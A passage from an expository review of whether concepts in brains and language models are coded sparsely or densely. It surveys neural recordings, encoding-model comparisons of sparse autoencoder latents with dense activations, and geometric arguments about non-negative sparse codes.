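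Berkes and his colleagues recorded from V1 in ferrets of different ages while the animals watched natural films. Sparseness fell with visual experience, both across neurons at one moment and across time for each neuron. They also compared awake rats with rats under different levels of anaesthesia and found sparser activity under anaesthesia. If the visual system were optimised for sparseness, activity should be sparser in mature, awake animals than in young or anaesthetised ones.

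The result from Berkes and colleagues counts against the claim that visual cortex learns by making its activity as sparse as it can, though it is compatible with a mature code that is fairly sparse in absolute terms. Olshausen and Field's objective also rewarded preserving the image, which could explain why activity becomes less sparse with age. A young animal's V1 may preserve little of the image, and preserving more could require more active neurons. But the sparse coding model that Berkes and colleagues tested included both terms, and it predicted the opposite of the trend they measured.

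The finding about anaesthesia also affects other evidence, since some of the recordings that people cite for sparse coding come from anaesthetised animals.

### Concept cells

Some of the most selective neurons found in people are in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories. Recordings of these neurons come from patients who have electrodes implanted for clinical reasons, typically people with severe epilepsy whose doctors need to find where their seizures begin (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*).

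In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed each patient about 90 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings, then several new pictures of whatever had produced a response. They recorded from 993 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons whose signals the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different views of the same person or thing. One unit responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

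Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) later tested whether such a neuron's response still reveals which picture of a person the patient is looking at. In visual areas of the cortex, graded differences in firing carry such detail. In the medial temporal lobe, the researchers could use the responses to tell pictures of the same person apart in only a minority of cases, though responses to pictures often differed from responses to spoken or written names.

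Each of these neurons must respond to more than one thing, even though they look like evidence for a one-hot code in the brain. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, traces the idea of such a code through several earlier proposals, including the "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. A researcher who shows 100 pictures has almost no chance of finding the only Jennifer Aniston neuron among hundreds of millions, so there must be many of them, each responding to other things as well. When the researchers tested the Aniston unit again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*.

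*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) uses probability theory to estimate what share of all stimuli a neuron in this region responds to, based on how many recorded units responded and how many pictures triggered a response. The estimate is about half a percent. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to some 50 to 150 of them.

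Such a neuron can look as if it responds to only one thing because the patient sees a small set of pictures. If each picture has a 0.5% chance of activating it, the neuron has a 61% chance of responding to none of 100 pictures and a 30% chance of responding to exactly one. Among the neurons that respond at all, 77% will respond to a single picture, although each would also respond to dozens of things the patient never saw.

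Other sampling biases have the opposite effect, making neurons seem less selective than they are. Researchers often choose pictures of people and places that the patient knows well, which are more likely to produce a response than pictures chosen at random. Electrodes also miss neurons that stay silent throughout the session, so the recorded sample contains too many active ones. For both reasons, the true share of neurons that respond to a random stimulus is probably below half a percent. The estimate also depends on how large an increase in firing counts as a response. A strict threshold leaves out weaker changes, which may also carry information.

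Neurons may also differ widely in how often they respond, which a single average doesn't show. If every unit had a 0.5% chance of responding to each of about 90 pictures, more than a third of the 993 units should have responded to at least one, but only 13% did. The medial temporal lobe may contain a minority of fairly responsive neurons and a majority that hardly ever respond.

### Neurons that mix variables

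In the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and following rules, many neurons respond to more than one feature of a task. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Depending on the trial, the monkeys then had to recognise the sequence or reproduce it with eye movements. The 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

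Many neurons responded to particular combinations of picture, position and type of test. A neuron might fire for a particular picture only when it came second in a recognition trial. To see whether these combinations mattered, the researchers removed each neuron's average preference for a single variable, such as the type of test. They could still read that variable from the neurons' combined activity.

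A small example shows why such neurons are useful. Suppose one neuron signals the rule $x$ and another the picture $y$, each either 0 or 1, and the animal should respond only if exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the two neurons with a cut-off can do this, because $x$ and $y$ should each trigger a response on their own but not together. Adding a third neuron that fires only for the combination, with activity $xy$, solves the problem:

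$$\text{response} = x + y - 2xy.$$

The third neuron adds a dimension to the set of patterns, so a simple readout can separate more of them. The number of dimensions was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made errors, mainly because the mixed part of the responses weakened. This suggests that mixed selectivity is useful for the task, but the correlation doesn't prove that mixed selectivity caused the correct answers.

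This evidence weakens the claim that neurons are readable more than the claim that they are sparse. The neuron for $xy$ is more selective than the other two, because it fires in only one of the four conditions and they each fire in two. In theoretical work, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) found that neurons with random mixtures of inputs worked best when each responded to about 10% of inputs. A population can be fairly sparse even if none of its neurons can be labeled with a single property.

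Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, object to sparse coding itself, mainly because it limits generalisation. In a very sparse code, two similar situations may share few active neurons or none. This low overlap protects old associations, but it also prevents what an animal learns in one situation from carrying over to the other.

They also argue that the brain can get the benefits of sparse coding by other means. Many connections between neurons are "silent" (they exist but have practically no effect), and inhibitory neurons can suppress unwanted responses. With both, a network can learn quickly and store many memories without extremely sparse activity. In Sacouto and Wichert's memory, every connection is either on or off and nothing inhibits a wrongly activated neuron. The steep loss of capacity calculated for it with denser patterns therefore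 need not apply to a brain with better ways of suppressing errors.

The objection is strongest against extremely sparse codes. A sparse code can still generalise if similar items share active neurons, as "dog" and "horse" share "animal" in the invented code at the start.

### Single neurons and word meaning

In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) studied how neurons respond to the meanings of ordinary words, rather than to pictures of celebrities or sequences of objects. They recorded neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of neurosurgical patients listening to sentences, and used word embeddings to group the words into nine domains of meaning, such as animals, actions and food.

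About 14% of the 133 recorded neurons, roughly two per domain, responded selectively to at least one domain, and most of these preferred only one. The code was selective for broad categories, not individual words. Responses also depended on context. Neurons distinguished words that sound alike, such as "sun" and "son", and carried less information about meaning when words came in lists rather than sentences. Their combined activity predicted a word's domain well above chance but far from perfectly.

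Franch and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*. They recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while patients listened to stories. Individual neurons tended to respond to words from several unrelated categories, so the code was distributed, with each word's meaning spread across the population. Words with more different embeddings also evoked more different patterns of activity, but only when a language model computed the embeddings from the surrounding text. When each word had a single fixed embedding, the relation was reversed. The neurons resemble the mixed dimensions of SVD more than the dimensions of NNSE.

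In the same year, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues reported highly selective responses again in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*. Patients learned two stories involving the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to that person or place, 97% responded the same way in both stories during learning, and all did so during recall.

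Differences in method may explain much of this disagreement. Studies of concept cells look for strong responses to things the patient knows well, and then test those neurons further. Franch and colleagues analysed responses to a continuous stream of ordinary words, where even weak changes in firing contribute to the result. The hippocampus could contain a few neurons that respond strongly to Jennifer Aniston and many others whose small changes in firing together distinguish "river" from "road". The two hippocampal studies also examined different things, one the identity of known people and places and the other the meanings of words in context. All of these recordings come from small numbers of patients, with electrodes positioned for medical reasons.

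### From neurons to features

Even if we knew exactly how sparse the brain's code is, we would not know how many features a concept has. Suppose a region contains 10 million neurons and 1% of them are active when someone thinks of a dog. That pattern is sparse, but its 100,000 active neurons could still represent each of the roughly 700 features per concept in Suresh and colleagues' checked table with more than 140 neurons of its own.

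A description with few features can also correspond to a dense neural code. If "animal" and "pet" were each a pattern of strong and weak firing over the same 100 neurons, thinking of a dog could change the activity of all 100, even though the description had only two features. Klindt and colleagues cite their earlier finding that weighted combinations of units were, on average, easier to interpret than single units, both in artificial vision networks and in recorded neural responses to images. This suggests that the neuron is not always the right place to look for a feature.

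Concept cells are extremely selective but may not represent features at all. A neuron that responds to any photograph of Jennifer Aniston indicates who is present without describing her as a woman, an actress or an American. If it also responds to Lisa Kudrow, the link may be a television series the patient remembers rather than a property in the usual sense. The semantic domains that Jamali and colleagues studied are closer to the features in the plausibility argument, but only nine domains cover the whole vocabulary, so they are far coarser than features such as wheels, antennae or a long neck.

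## Whether sparse codes match people better than dense ones

Recordings of neurons can't settle how many features a concept has, but researchers can also compare a sparse code and a dense code for the same words to see which agrees better with people's judgements or brain responses. Such comparisons bear on the transfer premise, the idea that a model computed from text should store meanings in the same form as people do. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell assumed this premise, and in their brain-imaging test the two kinds of code performed equally well.

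### Two readings of the transfer premise

The premise could be about models meant to describe people. An artificial heart pump with a spinning rotor can keep a patient alive, but it would be a wrong account of how the heart works. Similarly, a psychologist's model of word meaning is partly wrong if it predicts people's judgements correctly but uses a code unlike theirs. On this reading, the premise is a scientific aim and needs no further defence.

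It could also be about every good language model, including those that companies build to answer questions or write software. This reading needs a further reason, because a device can do an organ's job without sharing its design, as a heart pump does. Researchers have suggested two reasons that might support it.

One argument is that brains and language models face similar problems. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites the "direct fit" view of Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, which attributes the resemblance between brains and models to similar computational objectives. Similar objectives could lead both to learn the same distinctions, but a system can store those distinctions in many forms.

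The other is that people and models learn from the same world, which has its own features. According to *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, networks that learn to classify things recover the features behind their data "up to linear mixing". Predicting the next word is such a task, with one class per token. If people learn the same features, their representations and the model's would share content. But linear mixing means that each dimension of the network may hold a weighted sum of features, so the theory doesn't determine what form the representations take. Researchers use sparse coding afterwards to undo the mixing.

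Language models do well with dense activations, so they evidently don't need sparse ones. A defender of the broad reading can reply that each dense activation is a superposition of a few active features. The premise then concerns the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts rather than the model's own dimensions.

Even the content that brains and language models represent seems to match only in part. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features between the Human Brain and Language Models* describes a method that breaks down brain responses and model activations into one set of sparse features, then labels each feature as shared, specific to the brain or specific to the model. In recordings of people listening to stories and other natural speech, features for language about the body, family and action tended to be specific to the brain, while those for colloquial expressions tended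 to be specific to the model.

### Word vectors with pictures and brain data

Fyshe, Talukdar, Murphy and Mitchell (2014), in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning*, extended NNSE to two tables of data at once. One table, $X$, came from text and the other, $Y$, from brain recordings of people reading words. The method minimises

$$\sum_i \Big( \lVert X_i - A_i D^{(x)} \rVert^2 + \lVert Y_i - A_i D^{(y)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A_i \rVert_1 \Big).$$

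Each table has its own dictionary, but the two tables share one non-negative code, $A_i$, for each word. Fyshe and her colleagues reported that these joint codes matched a behavioural measure of meaning more closely than codes computed from text alone. That advantage could come from the added brain data, so it is weak evidence that sparse codes are better than dense ones.

Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), again including Murphy, compared sparse and dense codes more directly in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*. They built eight dense codes, two from text, two from a vision network's responses to pictures, and four by joining a text code to a picture code. They then used NNSE or its joint version to make a sparse counterpart of each. The dense codes had 1,000 to 7,144 dimensions, while the sparse ones had only 200, or 1,000 for pictures alone.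 These sparse codes did not have the large number of features that Murphy and colleagues had expected.

The sparse codes did about as well as the dense ones on three sets of human similarity ratings. Derby and colleagues then trained a classifier for each property in the CSLB norms to predict from a concept's code whether people had listed that property. The table shows the classifiers' average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of predicted properties that were correct with the share of true properties found.

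| Source of the codes | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| Pictures | 29.7 | 18.8 |
| Text and pictures | 32.2 | 38.5 |

Much of the sparse codes' lead in the last row comes from a weak baseline. Dense codes that combined pictures with Word2Vec, one of the two text models, scored about 27, which is lower than the 32 Word2Vec scored alone. With GloVe, the other text model, the sparse combinations averaged 38.9 and the dense ones 37.2.

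Derby and colleagues also used brain recordings of nine people viewing pictures of 60 concepts. Some recordings were fMRI and others were magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They calculated how similar each concept was to every other, both in each code and in each participant's recordings. They then scored the agreement between code and brain in two ways. The first score was how often the similarities correctly matched two concepts to their brain responses, where guessing gives 50%. The second was a plain correlation between the two sets of similarities. The averages below cover all eight pairs of codes.

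| Test | Dense | Sparse | Pairs in which the sparse code was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, matching | 66.9% | 65.8% | 1 of 8 |
| MEG, matching | 66.7% | 66.3% | 3 of 8 |
| fMRI, correlation | 0.154 | 0.145 | 2 of 8 |
| MEG, correlation | 0.162 | 0.152 | 1 of 8 |

Derby and colleagues concluded from the correlations that sparse models came closest to the brain data and that sparsity is an important property of how the brain represents meaning. They based this on the single best model for each kind of recording. For fMRI, the best model was sparse, with a correlation of 0.168 against 0.164 for the best dense model. For MEG, a sparse and a dense model tied at 0.168 in the printed results. On average, dense models scored slightly higher than sparse ones on all four tests, but the differences are too small to show that dense models are better.

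Their clearest result in favour of sparse codes comes from comparing single dimensions. For each property in the norms, they found the dimension of each code that correlated with it most strongly. The best sparse dimension beat the best dense one for 63.2% of properties, and for 81.1% after they shortened the dense codes to the same length.

This test gives sparse dimensions a built-in advantage, however. Derby and colleagues set the sparse codes to be about 97% zeros, like the norms, and used rank correlation. Take a property that is true of a share $p$ of the concepts. A dense dimension, whose values all differ, can have a rank correlation with it of at most

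$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.30 for $p = 0.03$, even if it ranks exactly the right concepts at the top. A sparse dimension that is active for 3% of concepts would score about 0.48 if only half of those concepts had the property. A sparse dimension could therefore win with a worse grasp of the property, simply because it shares the norms' many zeros.

### Choosing the odd one out

Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, started from people's choices instead of text. Online workers saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers collected about 1.46 million choices covering 1,854 objects, then fitted a code $x$ for each object so that

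$$P(k \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

The more the codes of items $i$ and $j$ overlap, the more likely people are to reject the third item, $k$, as the odd one out. The fitting procedure required non-negative values and added an L1 penalty. It ended with 49 dimensions, most of them easy to label, for example as animal-related or food-related.

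These dimensions are sparse and non-negative because the method makes them so. The choices depend only on the dot products between codes, and rotating the codes doesn't change those products, so the sparsity penalty and the non-negativity constraint determine the axes.

The model's accuracy is more informative. It predicted about 65% of choices, where guessing would give 33% and no model could exceed about 67% because people's choices are inconsistent. A dense code could have done only about two percentage points better, so a sparse, non-negative code is enough to describe these judgements, though the result doesn't show that people need or use one.

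The small number of dimensions also fits poorly with the coverage premise, although the task may explain why there are so few. Three objects picked at random from 1,854, such as a dog, a hammer and a cake, usually differ in obvious ways, so people rarely need the finer features that separate one kind of hammer from another for the task.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to language models, including one that could also process images. They derived 66 sparse, non-negative dimensions from 4.7 million choices, and many of these dimensions were interpretable and similar to the human ones. The method again imposed the sparsity. These models presumably compute with dense activations, like other language models, but their choices still fit a sparse code. The same could be true of people,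 so a sparse description of someone's choices is weak evidence that their mental representation is sparse.

### Brain responses to sentences and stories

Other researchers have compared sparse and dense codes on brain responses to running language. They use encoding models, which *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* describes as linear regressions that predict each voxel's activity from features of the stimulus. The choice of features is a hypothesis about what kind of information the voxel represents.

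Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, argue that dense embeddings make the results of such regressions impossible to interpret. Because of superposition, different combinations of features can give the same prediction, so a researcher can't tell which features a voxel responds to. They translate each word's dense embedding into a longer, sparse and non-negative list of "concept atoms", in which each atom's weight has a meaning. They report that a model using these atoms predicted brain activity in fMRI data from people listening to stories as well as conventional dense models did. It also let them separate overlapping brain maps for time, space and number.

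Guo and colleagues compared how well an SAE and the dense activations it was trained on predict brain activity. Eight people had each spent about six hours listening to 27 stories. The researchers trained the SAE on activations from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had 16,384 latents, of which about 50 were active per token. They then fitted regressions to predict brain activity from each representation, using some of the stories for fitting and the others for testing. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity at one of the layers that gave the best predictions.

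| Features | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Dense activations | 0.310 |
| All SAE latents | 0.304 |
| Latents with a semantic label | 0.285 |
| Principal components of the activations | 0.251 |
| Random latents with the same total variance as the semantic ones | 0.213 |
| Random latents, as many as the semantic ones | 0.198 |
| Ratings of single words, such as concreteness and emotion | 0.194 |

The dense activations did slightly better than the latents in all eight participants, by 0.004 to 0.008. A full set of principal components is a rotation of the activations and should predict equally well, so the lower score for principal components in this table presumably comes from components that the researchers left out. That comparison therefore doesn't really test sparse codes against dense ones.

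Guo and colleagues also varied how sparse the code was. The correlation was 0.296 with 30 active latents per token, 0.304 with 50 and 0.303 with 80. If the brain's code were very sparse and the regression could detect this, we might expect sparser SAEs to predict better, but there is no sign of that in this range.

Labels for single latents let Guo and colleagues run a test that required sorting dimensions by meaning, which they could not have done with dense ones. They sorted the semantic latents into five kinds, such as concrete, emotional and spatial, and used earlier brain research to predict which of five brain regions each kind would match. They report that seven of the 25 combinations of kind and region were statistically significant, and that six of those seven were among the ten they had predicted. Chance would produce that much agreement less than 1% of the time.

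Some of the paper's figures conflict, though. Guo and colleagues report seven significant combinations but name eight. They also report that removing the semantic latents lowered the explained variance by 0.14, although the full model explained only 0.092. The overall comparison of dense and sparse codes doesn't depend on these figures, but the more detailed results need checking.

### Eighteen latents per voxel

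*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and a very strong scanner. Eight people heard each of 200 sentences three times. The dense baseline was the model's 2,304-dimensional activation at layer 12. The researchers compared it with two SAEs trained by others, a JumpReLU SAE with about 16,400 latents and a "Matryoshka" SAE with about 32,800. The Matryoshka SAE learns its latents in five nested groups. The first 128 latents must give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and each later group adds finer detail.

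For each voxel, Lepori and colleagues used the lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty on its weights, to select a small set of latents. They then fitted a ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, on those latents. They always included surprisal, a measure of how improbable a sentence's words are under a language model, as a predictor to avoid mistaking a response to difficult sentences for a response to their content. In another control, they paired brain responses with mismatched features.

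The Matryoshka latents predicted about as well as the dense activations, and the JumpReLU latents somewhat worse. All three did better than the mismatched features. Both the dense and the sparse features clearly helped for voxels tuned to abstract or concrete content, but neither improved on surprisal alone for voxels that respond to hard sentences. The general pattern held in two other data sets, one of people reading 1,000 sentences and one of people listening to nine stories.

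The lasso selected an average of 18 Matryoshka latents per voxel. This falls within the 10 to 20 properties that people list for a concept, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The economy premise is about how many features are active for one word or sentence, whereas the 18 latents describe one voxel's responses across all the sentences. A voxel also pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its responses can't be used to tell how sparsely those neurons fire.

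The lasso itself probably explains much of why so few latents were kept per voxel, because with 200 sentences and thousands of candidates, it has to discard nearly all of them. In the brain's language regions, it kept about as many dense dimensions per voxel as Matryoshka latents.

The chosen latents still made sense in many cases. Voxels tuned to abstract content responded more to sentences that activated a latent for emotions and relationships, which the lasso selected for 144 of 160 such voxels. They responded less to sentences that activated a latent for scenes and locations, which it selected for 156. The second latent therefore has a negative weight, even though the latents are never negative. A non-negative code does not lead to a purely additive account of the brain, because the presence of a feature can still lower a voxel's response.

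Two of the most frequently selected latents are active on the first token of a text and had little to do with meaning. Because Lepori and colleagues averaged each latent over the whole sentence, these two had higher values for sentences with fewer tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a higher token count meant that the model had split rare words into pieces. A latent can evidently help predict brain activity for reasons that a label based on its top examples would not reveal.

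Lepori and colleagues checked how reliable the selections were by splitting the sentences in half. How often each latent was chosen across voxels was similar in the two halves, with correlations of 0.87 for abstract voxels and 0.85 for concrete ones. But the latents chosen for a single voxel overlapped by only 24% and 19%, respectively. That is far above chance given the number of latents, but the list for any one voxel is only a rough guide.

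The first 128 Matryoshka latents, which are the most general and make up 0.4% of the total, predicted activity in language regions better than all the others combined. A lack of active latents in the finer groups doesn't explain this, since those groups had thousands that were active for at least one sentence. The result does not support the idea that having many narrow features gives a better match to people, though measurements finer than a voxel might give a different result.

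Features can be readable without coming from a sparse code. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* describes encoding models built from yes/no questions about short stretches of a story. Each feature is a question in plain English, so it is readable from the start. Language models answered 606 such questions, and a selection step kept only 35. The researchers report that the encoding models predict fMRI responses accurately. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, a related question-based method scored 0.278, close to the 0.285 of the semantic latents.

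### Why a tie says little about form

Across these studies, sparse codes predict human data about as well as dense ones, and their dimensions are easier to label. Linear regression is largely insensitive to the form of the code, so the similar scores cannot establish whether people's concepts are sparse.

As in the 2012 brain test, the regression's weights can undo any rotation of the code. An SAE does more than rotate, because it adds dimensions and sets negative values to zero, but its decoder leads to a similar result. Since $\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$, any linear prediction from the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$, with weights $\beta$, is also a linear prediction from the latents $h$:

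$$\beta \cdot \hat{x} = (W_D^\top \beta) \cdot h + \beta \cdot b_D.$$

If an SAE reconstructs the activations well, its latents contain nearly everything a linear regression could have used from those activations. Guo and colleagues' SAEs captured at least 94% of the variation in the activations, and the remainder barely predicted brain activity (correlation 0.031). We would therefore expect the latents to score close to the dense activations whatever form the brain's code takes. The latents' slightly lower score may come from the regression's penalty on large weights, which can make the same prediction harder to learn from the latents when data is limited.

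The reverse isn't guaranteed, so a sparse code could in principle match people better than a dense one. Suppose a voxel's response is 1 whenever feature B is present and 0 otherwise, where B is one of the three features A, B and C from the earlier superposition example, which share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees. If a sparse code has one latent for each feature, a regression can predict the response from B's latent alone. A regression on the two dense dimensions can fit the cases where exactly one feature is present, but the same weights then predict 1/3 instead of 0 when no feature is present, and 2/3 instead of 1 when B and C occur together.

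If brain responses followed individual features of this kind, and the SAE had learned the right ones, its latents should have an advantage. None of these fMRI comparisons showed one, but noise in the recordings could hide a small advantage, as could the difficulty of choosing among thousands of latents with only a few hundred sentences.

A penalty that depends on the axes is more sensitive to the form of the code. Musacchio (2026), in *Sparse component analysis*, gives the example of two processes that never occur together, with the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotated by 45 degrees, these become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). To predict a voxel that responds with 1 to the first process and 0 to the second, a regression needs weights of (1, 0) in the original code and (0.71, 0.71) in the rotated one. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so ridge regression penalizes them equally. The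 absolute weights add up to 1 in the original code and 1.41 in the rotated one, so the lasso penalizes the original less.

If the axes of a sparse code lined up with what voxels respond to, the lasso should keep fewer latents than dense dimensions. In the language regions that Lepori and colleagues studied, it kept about as many Matryoshka latents as dense dimensions, and typically more JumpReLU latents. This is weak evidence against such an alignment, although the small number of sentences limits how many dimensions of either kind the lasso can keep.

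## Why a sparse, non-negative code could have meaningful dimensions

Many neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex and the human hippocampus respond to mixtures of unrelated things. A model whose code resembled the brain's could therefore be just as hard to read, so the argument that sparse, non-negative codes are readable can't rest on that resemblance. The best available argument, which is mostly geometric, is that such a code will tend to give each feature its own dimension if the features behind the data are rarely present and never negative.

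### Turning the axes

Suppose two features, A and B, account for everything in the data, and the correct code gives each its own dimension. Rotating that code 45 degrees clockwise produces another code with the same distances and angles between items.

| Item | Correct code | L1 cost | Turned code | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 |
| B only | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
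| A and B | (1, 1) | 2 | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 |

If the features occur one at a time, only the first two rows apply. The turned code then has two active dimensions per item instead of one, a sparsity penalty of 1.41 per item instead of 1, and a negative number for one item. Either the sparsity penalty or a ban on negative numbers would exclude it. Cosine scores and ridge regression still give the same results for both codes.

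If A and B always occur together, only the last row applies, and the turned code has the lower L1 penalty. Its single active dimension means "A and B". The L1 penalty therefore selects the wrong axes, and non-negativity does not prevent this because the turned code contains no negative numbers.

Most data lie in between. Let $q$ be the share of items with both features, among items that have at least one. The average penalty is $1 + q$ for the correct code and 1.41 for the turned code, so the correct code has the lower penalty as long as $q$ is below 41%. (Turning the axes by less than 45 degrees never gives a lower penalty than both.) If A and B are independent and each is present in a share $p$ of all items, then $q = p/(2-p)$, which reaches 41% when $p$ is about 59%. If each feature is present in only 5% of items, $q$ is 2.6%.

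SVD does much worse on the same data. It picks the directions that capture the largest total of squared values. If A and B are equally common and even 1% of items contain both, those are exactly the turned directions, and the second has A at one end and B at the other. Equal frequencies make this an extreme case, but it helps explain how the 2012 SVD model could have a dimension with "government" at one end and "species" at the other.

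Whether a turned code stays non-negative depends on which combinations of features occur, not on how often they occur. Any turn that does more than swap the dimensions gives a negative number to "A only" or "B only", so a few items of each are enough to rule it out. But a code can still mix features without negative numbers, for example by storing A + B on one dimension and B on the other, or by adding 0.71 to the second dimension of the turned code for every item. Both changes increase total activity, so ruling them out also requires a penalty on activity.

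### Non-negativity with an energy cost

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) analyzed the effect of penalizing neurons' energy use. In their model, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of independent factors, such as an animal's location and its position relative to an object, plus a constant large enough to keep the activity from falling below zero. Energy is the average squared activity.

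Take two factors that vary evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that carries $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ can fall to −1.4, so it needs a constant of 1.4, and its energy is $1/3 + 1.4^2 = 2.29$. A neuron that carries $e_1$ alone varies just as much but needs a constant of only 1, which gives an energy of 1.33. In general, for factors with variance $\sigma^2$ that range from $-a$ to $a$, the total energy is

$$\left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right) C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|,$$

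where $M_{jk}$ is the weight of factor $k$ in neuron $j$ and $C$ is the total variance of the neurons' activity, which the theorem holds fixed. The second term is zero only if no neuron mixes factors.

This result doesn't guarantee that the code keeps every factor, because a code in which one neuron encodes a single factor and the rest are inactive uses equally little energy. Whittington and his colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for codes that must let a linear readout reconstruct the data. It assumes that the factors enter the data at equal strength and along perpendicular directions.

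The published proof of the second theorem contained an error, which a corrected version fixes by assuming that the neurons depend linearly on the factors. Without that assumption the theorem is false. The counterexample rotates the two factors by 45 degrees into the mixtures $u = (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (e_1-e_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Each mixture gets two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, just as temperature can be split into "hot" and "cold". Every neuron depends on both factors, yet the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code.

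Splitting the original factors in the same way also gives an energy of 2/3. So in this example, minimizing energy does not favor the right axes once neurons can split a quantity in two, as the ReLU latents of a sparse autoencoder can.

An L1 penalty would not help here either, because it is slightly lower for the mixture. The average of $|u| + |v|$ is about 0.94, while the average of $|e_1| + |e_2|$ is 1. In simulations with factors like these, Whittington and colleagues found that sparsity penalties did not separate them at any strength they tried. The factors are nonzero in practically every item, so the data have no sparsity that could help separate them. Mutually exclusive categories are closer to the first two rows of the table. For these, the corrected paper proves that non-negativity and low energy give each category its own neurons, and it notes that a sparsity constraint could do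 the same.

The assumption of independent factors is stronger than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, ask when it saves energy to replace a mixed neuron with two neurons that carry one variable each. For uncorrelated variables, the answer depends only on the constants that keep the neurons' activity non-negative. Suppose two variables each range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons need a constant of 1 each, which adds $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ to the energy. If both variables can be at their lowest together, a neuron that carries their sum needs a constant of 2, which adds $2^2 = 4$. But if that combination never occurs and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron adds only $1.2^2 = 1.44$ and uses less energy than the two separate neurons.

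The optimal linear code therefore separates the variables whenever the data include every combination of their extreme values, even if the variables are strongly correlated. For two features that are each either present or absent, this condition is met when some items have neither feature, some have only the first, some have only the second and some have both. Dorrell and colleagues built a data set in which removing a single data point changed the best code from one that separates the variables to one that mixes them.

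The pattern also held roughly in nonlinear networks. In one task, each picture contained one lit pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. Leaving out extreme combinations of region and position made individual neurons mix the two far more than leaving out combinations along the diagonal did.

These theorems therefore support non-negativity more than sparsity, and only when there is also a penalty on energy use. They also assume enough neurons to represent the variables separately, and a network in superposition has too few.

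### More features than dimensions

In superposition, no rotation can separate the features, so recovering them requires a longer code. This is possible in principle if few features are active at a time and their directions are sufficiently distinct. Suppose that at most $k$ features are active in any item. Two different explanations of the same activation then differ in at most $2k$ features, and both can fit only if some weighted combination of those features' directions adds up to zero. If no set of $2k$ or fewer directions can cancel in this way (the "spark" condition), only one explanation has $k$ or fewer active features.

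In the earlier example, features A, B and C point in three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. No two of them can cancel, but all three together can, so the condition holds only for $k = 1$. Requiring non-negative activations extends this to $k = 2$. If only B and C are active, the only other way to produce the same vector is to add the same amount to all three activations or subtract it from all three. Adding makes all three features active, which exceeds the limit of two, and subtracting makes A negative.

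The spark condition ensures that there is one right answer, but finding it by trying every possible set of features would take far too long. Under a somewhat stricter condition on the directions, minimising the L1 cost finds the same answer. Klindt and colleagues give the standard estimate of how many dimensions this takes. To recover $K$ active features out of $N$ with high probability, the number of dimensions must exceed roughly

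$$K \ln\frac{N}{K},$$

times a constant that the estimate leaves open. The table applies it to some numbers from earlier sections and one larger stock of features.

| Stock of features, $N$ | Active features, $K$ | $K \ln(N/K)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 50 | 290 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 495 |
| 16,384 | 820 | 2,456 |
| 8,200 (listed properties) | 20 | 120 |
| 8,200 (checked properties) | 700 | 1,723 |

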